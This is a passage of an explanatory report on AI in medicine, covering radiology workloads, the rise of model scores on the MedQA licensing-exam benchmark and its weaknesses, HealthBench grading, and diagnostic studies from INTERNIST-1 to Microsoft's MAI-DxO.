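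Rules on liability and payment protect a minimum role for radiologists, but they do not stop AI from reducing the work. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the radiologist Ángel Morales says European law requires effective supervision by a radiologist. In the United States, Medicare pays a doctor a fee for interpreting a scan, so a hospital that left the doctor out could lose that income. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, yet the number of readings still fell by 44%.

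Rising demand best explains the growth in jobs. If AI cut the reading work per scan by 44%, hospitals would need to do about 79% more scans to keep radiologists equally busy. Demand also rose when radiologists switched from film to digital images. Mousa describes how the switch raised their productivity at one hospital by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT. Between 2000 and 2008, scans per insured American rose by 60%.

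It is less clear that cheaper reading caused the extra scans, because demand would probably have grown anyway as populations aged and scanners got better and faster. AI can also create work directly. Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist, says that chest X-ray software often flags nipples as suspected tumours, and that AI currently gives radiologists more work than it saves.

### Whether the forecast was only early

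Hinton's defence has some support. The five-year version of his prediction failed, because in 2021 no system could read the full range of scans as well as a radiologist. By the ten-year deadline, software had matched or beaten most radiologists in tests of mammograms and abdominal CT. If progress continues, image reading could become mostly automatic in the 2030s, and people would then remember the forecast as off by a few years.

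But the claim that the forecast was "wrong on timing, not direction" cannot be tested without a new date. It also leaves open whether better software will reduce the number of radiologists or just let them handle more scans. Counting radiologists is not enough to tell. The 55% growth in their number at the Mayo Clinic could mean that AI saved no work, or that it saved a lot while the number of scans rose even faster.

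Radiologist hours per 1,000 scans, adjusted for scan type, and total hours worked would be better evidence. Both could be compared across hospitals that adopt AI at different times. If Hinton's forecast was early, hours per scan should fall faster than the number of scans rises, and vacancies and relative pay should eventually fall too. If he misunderstood the job, hours per scan may fall while total hours hold steady or grow. The share of scans that hospitals report without a radiologist would separately measure how far software has replaced human judgement.

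Breast screening is a good first place to look for AI's effect on radiologists' jobs. Sweden invites most eligible women every 18 months to two years, so cheaper reading does not automatically lead to more mammograms, and adopting AI should free radiologists' time. Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, said they could spend it on other clinical tasks and shorten patients' waiting times (AJMC, 2026). Staffing records would show whether hospitals use the time that way or hire fewer radiologists.

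## Medical licensing questions: a test exhausted in a few years

General language models still read scans worse than radiologists, but they do much better when the findings are already described in words, as they are in medical exam questions. MedQA is a standard collection of these questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, with 12,723 English questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which most American doctors must pass to practise. They took the questions from real and mock exams that were free online, set aside 1,273 as a test, and left the rest for developing programs.

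Each question has four options, only one of them right. Here is an invented example:

> A 34-year-old woman has lost 5 kg in two months despite eating well. She feels hot, and her heart races. Her pulse is 112 beats per minute, her thyroid gland is evenly enlarged, and her eyes bulge. What is the most likely cause?
>
> A. Antibodies that stimulate the thyroid
> B. A single overactive lump in the thyroid
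> C. A viral infection of the thyroid
> D. Too many thyroid hormone tablets

The answer is A. The solver has to recognise Graves' disease from the description and then know what causes it.

Studies usually compare programs with a pass mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%. The pass mark is roughly the minimum for a licence, so a program that reaches it matches the weakest candidates who qualify. The expert score is less certain than it looks, since *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) quotes it from earlier research without a margin of error.

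Guessing also raises scores. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. A score of 60% therefore corresponds to knowing 47% of the answers, and 87% to knowing 83%.

### From 37% to 97%

The table shows how the best scores rose. The rows from December 2022 to November 2024 come from papers by Google and by Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, so the companies were mostly testing their own or a partner's models.

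| Date | System | Score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Best program in the original paper | 36.7% | Textbook search and a small language model |
| 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model | 60.2% | Larger model, step-by-step reasoning |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM, the basis of Med-PaLM | 67.6% | Scale |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | Better general model, medical fine-tuning |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% | Prompting |
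| April 2024 | Med-Gemini | 91.1% | Medical fine-tuning, web search |
| November 2024 | o1-preview | 96.0% | Longer reasoning before answering |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 | 96.2% | Newer general model |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | Newer general model |

The 2020 program searched 18 textbooks for relevant passages and compared them with each answer option. Jin and colleagues thought the search limited the program's performance, because many questions require several facts and the program could not use one fact to look for the next. In the thyroid example, a passage about bulging eyes might not mention antibodies.

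Larger models didn't need the search because they had learned much of the material in training. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) reached the pass mark with a general model by showing it a few solved questions, telling it to reason step by step and combining its answers from several attempts. Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored seven points higher. Google then tuned it on sample answers from clinicians to make Med-PaLM, which wrote better long answers but scored about the same on the exam.

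Med-PaLM 2 gained another 19 points. Fine-tuning, or further training on medical examples, probably explains less of this than the model's name suggests, since Nananukul and Kejriwal list a 2023 score of 86.1% for GPT-4, which had no special medical training. Microsoft's Medprompt method also raised the public version of GPT-4 from 81.7% to 90.2% through better instructions, without retraining it. It gave the model similar solved questions, had it write out its reasoning, and repeated each question with the options in a different order before taking the most common answer. OpenAI later trained o1-preview to reason at length by itself, which made most of this prompting unnecessary.

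Specialised products have not kept an advantage over general models. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues gave 500 MedQA questions to GPT-5 and to two tools sold to doctors. GPT-5 scored 96.2%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4%. The Gemini 3.1 Pro score comes from a later comparison by researchers at the same hospital, described in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Small models have also improved. Qwen 3.5 9B, which a hospital could run on its own computers, scored 91.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, higher than GPT-4 did in 2023.

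A program first scored above the expert baseline just over three years after the 2020 paper. The 2020 program scored only 12 points above random guessing, so those three years cover most of the improvement from an untrained person's score to an expert's. They leave out earlier years, when programs would have done little better than guess.

### Why the last few points carry little information

Near the top, the ranking depends on a few questions. GPT-5 scored 96.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 94.1% to 97.6%, and its lead over Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 94.6%, could easily be due to chance. In September 2026 OpenEvidence reported a perfect score for a new model, Darwin, on 660 MedQA questions. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the company's scores for three rivals as 99.7%, 99.2% and 99.1%, which works out to two, five and six wrong answers.

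OpenEvidence also claimed 100% on the licensing exam in 2025, shortly before its public tool scored 89.6% in the independent test. The two results may come from different models, since OpenEvidence credited the perfect score to a newly developed system.

Some of the official answers are also unreliable. Clinicians who rechecked the MedQA test for Google's Med-Gemini paper judged 7.4% of the questions unfit for use because information was missing, the official answer was wrong, or more than one answer was reasonable. A model that got every sound question right and guessed at random on the rest would score about 94%. Higher scores on the full test could come from memorised answers, or from flawed questions whose official answer is still the best guess.

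Nananukul and Kejriwal found more signs of this problem in four medical benchmarks, including MedQA. Twelve models all missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the official answer as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. This is weak evidence, because Claude may share the other models' mistakes, but these results are a good reason for doctors to check the questions.

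The models have probably also seen the questions in training, since the questions were online before Jin and colleagues collected them. To test for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the four options and asked them to write the question. The best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. This does not prove memorisation, since anyone with medical training could guess from the options above that the patient has an overactive thyroid. The models scored 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest, so familiarity may add a few points but cannot explain most of the score.

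Models score lower on newer questions, though these may simply be harder. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) introduced Medbullets, a set of exam-preparation questions posted online since 2022. GPT-4 did over 12% worse on it than on MedQA. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna still scored lower on Medbullets (89.1%) than on MedQA (94.7%).

### Taking away the choices or the right answer

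Multiple-choice options help a solver who could not have produced the answer unaided. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from MedQA, Medbullets and a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, the average score of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, with losses ranging from about 24 to 40 points. GPT-5.6 Luna remained the best model, but the paper's cost figures imply that its score fell from about 90% to 66%. The two models trained specifically for medicine, MedGemma 27B and MedGemma 4B, lost the most, at 37.6 and 40.0 points.

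Blind guessing accounts for part of the difference. A solver who knew 50.9% of the answers would gain about 12 points by guessing among four options on the rest. The other 19 points would come from eliminating bad options or recognising good ones. Some questions also become unclear without their options. A model that answered "Graves' disease" to the thyroid question would have the right diagnosis, but a strict grader might mark it wrong because the official answer is the antibodies.

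In another experiment, reported in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. The table shows how far each model's accuracy fell.

| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 |
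| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2 |

A model that worked out the answer before looking at the options should have lost little. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost the least. But the test is so small that one question is worth 1.5 points, and doctors might also do worse when the expected answer is missing.

These models are now old, but later work has found the same weakness. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a substantial drop in accuracy when none of the options is correct. *CLEAR* (2026), which tested 17 models on MedQA and two other question sets, calls their reluctance to choose "None of the Above" a humility deficit.

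### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how models respond in conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages.

Doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and assigned points to each criterion. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a woman writes that her father's face has suddenly drooped on one side. The criteria might give 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance and 4 for asking when it started, and take away 8 for suggesting that he wait until morning. A reply that only told her to call an ambulance would score 10 out of 14, or 71%.

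At launch, OpenAI reported 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3. Vishwanath and colleagues later reported 97.0% for GPT-5, but they used easier criteria that doctors had agreed on by consensus, so their result can't be compared with OpenAI's.

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, based on tasks from doctors' work. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that in about a third of the examples doctors were trying to make a model fail. For the human baseline, doctors in the relevant specialty wrote replies with no time limit and access to the web.

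| System | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.0 |
| OpenEvidence Darwin | 82.7 |

The first four rows come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The others come, in order, from LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. The scores for Claude Fable 5 and Darwin are the developers' own. The clinicians' version of ChatGPT raised GPT-5.4's score by 11 points, whereas GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 differ by only two.

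The score measures how many of the listed points a reply covers, so the doctors' 43.7 does not mean that most of their advice was bad. A good doctor may leave out points that a model would include. HealthBench Professional adjusts for length, which reduces the advantage of longer replies but may not remove it.

### Who grades the answers, and who writes the test

A model can mark thousands of replies cheaply. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. But Nananukul and Kejriwal cite evidence that an answer's length or presentation can sway model graders, and that these graders can favour text from similar models. This is a concern in the study by Vishwanath and colleagues, where one OpenAI model marked the answers and another won.

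OpenAI also has an interest in the results. It uses HealthBench to measure its progress, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. A company that repeatedly tunes its models to one set of criteria can raise the score faster than the quality of the advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI had not published its latest health results for outside review. Anthropic and OpenEvidence report higher scores, which suggests that the test does not simply favour OpenAI's models, but those companies also benefit from a high score.

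Independent tests avoid some of these problems. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network built NOHARM, which scores how much harm a model's advice could do to patients. Fortune (2026) reports that they ran 1,100 real cases through each model and collected about 13,000 judgements from doctors. Doximity's tool came first in July. OpenEvidence disputed that score, and in September it said Darwin did better than three leading general models on the same benchmark.

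A single average can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. About 15 of them (4.5%) involved a suicidal crisis, and three (0.9%) involved psychosis. A model could respond dangerously in all 18 and lose less than half a point from its overall score.

### What a perfect examination score leaves untested

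A model that answered every sound MedQA question correctly would know a great deal of textbook medicine and could apply it to a clear description of a patient. That would be a real achievement, since a doctor without that knowledge would be dangerous. But the question writer has already supplied the findings from the interview and examination, chosen the tests and left out most of the irrelevant detail.

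Models can do far worse when they have to gather the clinical findings themselves. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite research that turned MedQA cases into consultations, with information revealed in stages. Accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its original level. That research used older models, so the drop may be smaller now.

The exam also tests the model alone. OpenEvidence cautions that it benchmarked Darwin without a doctor, whereas doctors use such tools to help them decide.

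## Solving published diagnostic cases, 1959 to 2026

A clinicopathological conference is harder than a licensing exam question because it gives the solver no answer choices. At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, an invited doctor, the discussant, receives a real patient's written record, with the diagnosis removed. The discussant reasons through the case in front of colleagues and commits to a diagnosis. A pathologist then reveals what the biopsy, autopsy or other decisive test showed. The NEJM and its predecessor have printed these conferences since the 1920s.

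Robert Ledley, a dentist turned computer scientist, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist, gave programmers a reason to use published cases. In a 1959 article in *Science*, they described diagnosis as a kind of calculation that uses logic to rule out diseases that cannot produce the patient's findings, probability to rank the rest, and a judgement of value to decide which treatment is worth its risks. A computer could in principle do such a calculation, so researchers needed a way to check its answers. Published cases suited this purpose because nobody had chosen them to make a computer look good and new ones kept appearing.

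The record of machine diagnosis starts only two years after the chess record but is much patchier. Chess programs played each other constantly, while diagnosis has only a handful of studies, each with its own cases and scoring.

### From INTERNIST-1 to GPT-4

In 1982 Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers of the University of Pittsburgh described INTERNIST-1, a program with hand-written profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile recorded how strongly a finding suggested the disease and how often the finding occurred in patients with the disease. To rank diseases, the program gave each one points for the findings it explained and subtracted points for expected findings the patient lacked and for important findings the disease did not explain. It then prompted the user for the information that would best separate the leading disease from its closest alternatives.

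Miller and his colleagues tried INTERNIST-1 on 19 NEJM cases. Some patients had several diseases, so there were 43 confirmed diagnoses in all. The program got 25 right, the doctors who had treated the patients got 28, and the discussants got 35. Miller's team judged the program too unreliable for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or about the order in which symptoms had appeared.

Twelve years later Eta Berner and colleagues tested four programs, one of them a descendant of INTERNIST-1, on 105 difficult cases that ten experts had written up. Depending on the program, the list of suggested diagnoses included the correct one in 52% to 71% of cases. On average the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts considered reasonable, but added about two relevant ones per case that the experts had missed. An editorial in the same issue of the NEJM gave the programs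 a C.

Progress stalled partly because people had to supply all the medical knowledge. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the stall to the work of getting experts to state how findings and diseases are related. Language models avoid that work by learning from text. In 2023, Zahir Kanjee, Byron Crowe and Adam Rodman gave 70 NEJM cases to GPT-4, a general-purpose model. It listed the correct diagnosis in 64% of cases and ranked it first in 39%.

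The table puts these results beside later ones.

| Year | System | Cases | System's result | Doctors' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | INTERNIST-1 | 19 NEJM cases, 43 diagnoses | 58% of diagnoses | Treating doctors 65%, discussants 81% |
| 1994 | Four programs | 105 written by experts | 52–71% listed | No score |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 70 NEJM cases | 64% listed | None |
| 2023 | Google's medical model | 302 NEJM cases | 59.1% in top ten | 33.6% unaided, 44.4% with search |
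| 2024 | o1-preview | 143 NEJM cases | 78.3% listed | None in this experiment |
| 2025 | Microsoft's system with o3 | 304 NEJM cases | 85.5%, one answer only | 19.9% |
| 2026 | Microsoft's system with GPT-5 | 304 NEJM cases | 83.2%, one answer only | 36.1% with references |

GPT-4's 64% falls inside the range of the 1994 programs, but the scores alone don't measure the progress made in nearly thirty years. GPT-4 read the case as printed, while the older programs needed someone to read it, pick out the findings and enter them in the program's own vocabulary, which was a good part of the diagnostic work.

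### Brodeur and colleagues, experiment by experiment

The o1-preview result comes from a study by Brodeur and colleagues, released as the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) and published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. Its main experiment used the NEJM cases. Of the 70 cases GPT-4 had attempted, o1-preview listed an exact or very close diagnosis in 62 (88.6%), compared with 51 (72.9%) for GPT-4. The two tests took place at most 18 months apart, and the contamination check described earlier makes memorization of the cases an unlikely explanation.

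The model also chose the next test for the patient in 136 of the cases. Doctors judged its choice correct in 87.5% of them and unhelpful in 1.5%. It then wrote up its reasoning on 20 teaching cases and earned perfect marks on 78 of 80 responses, far more than the doctors described earlier. On five cases about managing patients, doctors using conventional resources had a median score of 34% and GPT-4 had 42%, while o1-preview scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.

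Other experiments showed no significant gain. o1-preview's first list of possibilities for each teaching case was no more likely than GPT-4's or the doctors' to include the dangerous conditions a doctor must not miss. On the six unpublished vignettes, the model's lead over doctors fell just short of statistical significance. It also did about as well as GPT-4 at estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test result. Doctors need to estimate these probabilities to decide whether a positive test should change anything, and a model can name the right disease without being able to estimate them.

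The last experiment used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full o1 model and two attending physicians made diagnoses from the same records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the team graded the diagnoses at three points, from triage (when staff decide who needs attention first) to admission. The graders did not know the source of each diagnosis. The table shows how many patients received an exact or very close diagnosis at triage and at admission.

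| | At triage | At admission |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 (67.1%) | 62 (81.6%) |
| First physician | 42 (55.3%) | 60 (78.9%) |
| Second physician | 38 (50.0%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The model's advantage was largest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission it led the better physician by two patients, which could easily be chance. The triage result is also uncertain, because a gap of 12 points on 76 patients would have a standard error of about 8 points if the two sets of answers were independent. The actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller because o1 and the physicians judged the same patients. Two physicians are too few to represent the profession, and at admission they differed from each other by more than o1 differed from the better one.

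This experiment is still the study's best evidence about ordinary practice, because the records contained whatever staff had typed at the time. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), an epocrates synopsis for clinicians, suggests using such models as adjuncts that give second opinions early in a patient's care.

Two weeks earlier, Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard had published a less favourable result. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), they found that current models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential. The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they scored the differential differently. Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit if the right disease was on the list, and ignored the quality of the other entries. Rao's team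 scored the differential as one of five separate skills, and summarised the five scores as the area of a polygon.

Scoring a model by the area it fills on a chart penalizes uneven skills more than averaging does. On a regular five-sided chart, a model that scores 90% on every skill fills 81% of the polygon. If one score falls to 20%, the average falls to 76%, but the area falls to 56%. A clinic might well want that larger penalty, because a doctor has to act on the differential before the final diagnosis is available.

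### How Microsoft's sequential test works

NEJM cases, like exam questions, present every finding at once, so the solver doesn't have to choose which questions to ask or which tests to order. G. Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett had modelled that choice as early as 1968, but the main series of language-model studies left it out. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025 into a test of how well a solver makes it.

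Each case begins with a summary of two or three sentences. The solver, a person or a program, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) has the full case file and provides only the findings the solver requests. It does not interpret results, and it rejects vague requests such as "blood work", so the solver has to name a specific blood test.

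Solvers often ask for information that isn't in the published case. At first the Gatekeeper replied that such results were not available, but solvers could infer from this that the request wouldn't lead them to the diagnosis. To prevent this, Nori and colleagues had the Gatekeeper invent results consistent with the rest of the case, without marking them as invented. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

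A running bill discourages solvers from ordering every test. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the solver orders a test. Each test adds its price from a large American health system's 2023 list. When the solver gives a final diagnosis, a second language model, o3, compares it with the confirmed one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely unchanged. Physicians at Microsoft regraded 112 answers and disagreed with o3 on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

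Nori and colleagues also built a system to take the test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It has one language model play five members of a medical panel. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After the debate, the system asks a question, orders a test or gives a diagnosis.

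The method helps when a question can replace a scan. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Given only a simple prompt, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered brain imaging and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO included a poison from inside the hospital among the possible causes. It reached the right diagnosis through a question about hand sanitizer and a confirming blood test, at a total cost of $795.

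### One case from start to finish

On 26 June 2025 the NEJM published the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on it the same day. The opening summary also listed thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen, in the middle of her chest, and around her heart and blood vessels.

MAI-DxO generated 15 questions in three rounds, all within one $300 visit. According to the answers, she had become breathless over two months, she was thirsty and passed a lot of urine, and scans had shown thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. The panel ranked IgG4-related disease, in which the immune system produces scar-like masses, as the most likely diagnosis. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood cancer in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues, was second, and lymphoma was third.

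MAI-DxO ordered a blood test for IgG4 because it was cheap, along with two other routine tests. The IgG4 level was normal, and the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its list. MAI-DxO then ordered a biopsy of the tissue near the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a test of the biopsy for the BRAF V600E mutation. The biopsy showed the expected histiocytes, the bones in both legs were abnormally dense, and the mutation was present. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease and repeated the answer when asked in a follow-up prompt if it was sure.

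The transcript labels each of the Gatekeeper's 21 replies as real or invented. Twelve were invented, including the normal IgG4 level, the bone X-rays and the description of the biopsy. The Gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis when it invented them. A real IgG4 test could have misled the panel, because some people with IgG4-related disease have normal levels and some without it have high ones. The invented result supported the correct diagnosis. MAI-DxO would probably have reached that diagnosis anyway, since the scans and the mutation were real, but a patient's results do not always agree so well.

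### Accuracy and cost in the 2025 preprint

Nori and colleagues tested models from several companies with a simple prompt, and then with MAI-DxO.

| Solver | Correct diagnosis | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
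| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the models attempted all 304. The models tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so this difference did not favour them. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorisation cannot explain the results. Nori and colleagues did not show those cases to the system's developers until its design was final.

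Most of the improvement came from better models. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29 points. With o3, the basic panel cut costs by 40% but added only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Across all models, the panel added an average of 11 points, with larger gains for weaker models.

Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), reported that its system diagnosed up to 85% of cases correctly, more than four times the doctors' rate, and at lower cost. The accuracy and the savings came from different versions of the system. The version that scored 85.5% spent well over twice as much per patient as the doctors did, and the version that spent less than the doctors scored 79.9%. That is still far above the doctors' rate, and a hospital would probably prefer the cheaper version.

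### How the doctors' score moved

The comparison with doctors is weaker than the comparison among models. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, and 17 worked in primary care while four were hospital generalists. They could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, and the best got 41% right.

Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban searching, because the doctors might have found the published cases and their diagnoses online, or a search engine might have shown them an AI-written answer. But the ban made the doctors work from memory on diseases many of them would never have seen, which no hospital would require.

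A peer-reviewed version of the study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, addressed part of this problem. Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026) gives the doctors' accuracy as 22.3% without reference materials and 36.1% with them. The system, now using GPT-5, scored 83.2%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* adds a second set of 325 emergency patients from a research database, on which the system scored 80.3% and doctors with references scored 46.8%.

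| Comparison | System | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| 2026, NEJM cases, no references | 83.2% | 22.3% | 3.7 |
| 2026, NEJM cases, references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases, references | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 |

The system's accuracy hardly varies across the table, but it falls from more than four times the doctors' accuracy to less than twice. Nearly all of that change comes from doctors doing better when they can use references and when the patients are more ordinary, so the smaller ratio does not mean that the system got much worse.

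The 1982 study suggests how much specialists might add. Its discussants got 81% of the diagnoses right, about the same as Microsoft's system. Their task was easier in one important way, because they had the whole case in front of them and time to prepare. But they were also the kind of specialists a hospital would send such patients to, and neither version of the Microsoft study tested doctors like them. INTERNIST-1 scored 58%, far above the 36.1% that generalists scored with references in 2026, but this doesn't show that the program was better than today's doctors, because it received the findings ready-made.

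Microsoft's system beat doctors by 33 points on its emergency patients, while o1 beat the two physicians in Boston by 3 and 12 points at admission. The patients and scoring rules differed, so these results do not contradict each other. One plausible reason for the larger gap is that the doctors in Microsoft's study had to type requests to a program to get each fact, while the Boston physicians read the record. If so, part of the 33 points reflects how well doctors use an unfamiliar chat window. The easiest way to test this would be to give both groups of doctors the same patients in both formats.

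### What the newer models changed

The *Science* version again compares plain models with the orchestrated system. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* adds those for GPT-5.5.

| Model | NEJM cases, alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
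| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

Anyone with access to GPT-5 could therefore get most of the accuracy without Microsoft's system. The system made almost no difference on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that gains naturally shrink as models approach a theoretical ceiling and that the system is meant to balance accuracy against cost, according to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026).

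The reply is reasonable for GPT-5 on the NEJM cases, where MAI-DxO cut the estimated bill by about $3,000, from $8,400. It is less convincing for the emergency cases, where costs barely changed either. It also does not fit GPT-5.5, which gained about 15 points on the NEJM cases after starting with a lower score than GPT-5. A newer model that does worse with a short prompt may just need more instruction about when to keep asking questions.

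Memorization is harder to rule out for these models than for o3. If the 304 cases are the same as those in the preprint, all of them appeared before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026. GPT-5.5's lower score without the panel is some evidence that it was not recalling memorized answers. Testing it on cases published after its training ended would settle whether it relies on memorization.

Microsoft also reports that its system's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests. But a test bill of about $5,400 for GPT-5 with MAI-DxO would be nearly double what doctors spent in the preprint. So Microsoft must be referring to a cheaper setting, or to doctors who ordered far more tests once they could look things up.

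### Objections to the tests

Both teams chose rare and confusing illnesses. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether the system is good at finding rare illnesses or at recognising common ones. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. A program that wrongly pursued a rare disease in 2% of ordinary patients could still score perfectly on NEJM cases, but a clinic using it would send 20 of every 1,000 ordinary patients for needless tests. The emergency patients added in 2026 are closer to ordinary practice, although all of them were ill enough to be admitted to hospital.

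Critics also object that generalists were the wrong comparison, because a family doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist rather than try to finish the diagnosis alone. Nori and colleagues answer that no single doctor could master every field these cases cover, and that language models combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. They ask whether it is fairer to compare the models with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team. An individual is the right comparison for a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialist within reach, but a teaching hospital calls for comparison with a team. No version of the test has measured how well a team performs.

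A third complaint is that NEJM cases, like exam questions, are too tidy, because their writers already know the answer. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, makes a related criticism of multiple-choice exams in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His test removes most of the summary but keeps the first few sentences, which can be revealing. For the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, they listed the places where her tissue had thickened, which a doctor would have needed several scans to discover.

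The Gatekeeper is also easier to get information from than a real patient. It answers in clinical language, has every date available and never misinterprets a question. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports the objection that a second AI agent fetched the details from existing records. Real patients forget their medicines, understate their drinking and mention the important symptom only as they leave. Nori and colleagues say they deliberately treated the Gatekeeper as an oracle to study the choice of questions and tests. That makes the experiment cleaner, but it leaves out the skill of taking a patient's history, which doctors spend much of their training learning.

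Neither study let the model see a scan or examine a patient. When MAI-DxO ordered an X-ray, the Gatekeeper supplied the radiologist's conclusion in words. In the Boston experiment, o1 also depended on what somebody had noticed and written down. Given how general models do on scans, a test that included the images would probably lower their scores. It would also lower a generalist doctor's score. Nori and colleagues expect that systems able to use images could eventually do better still.

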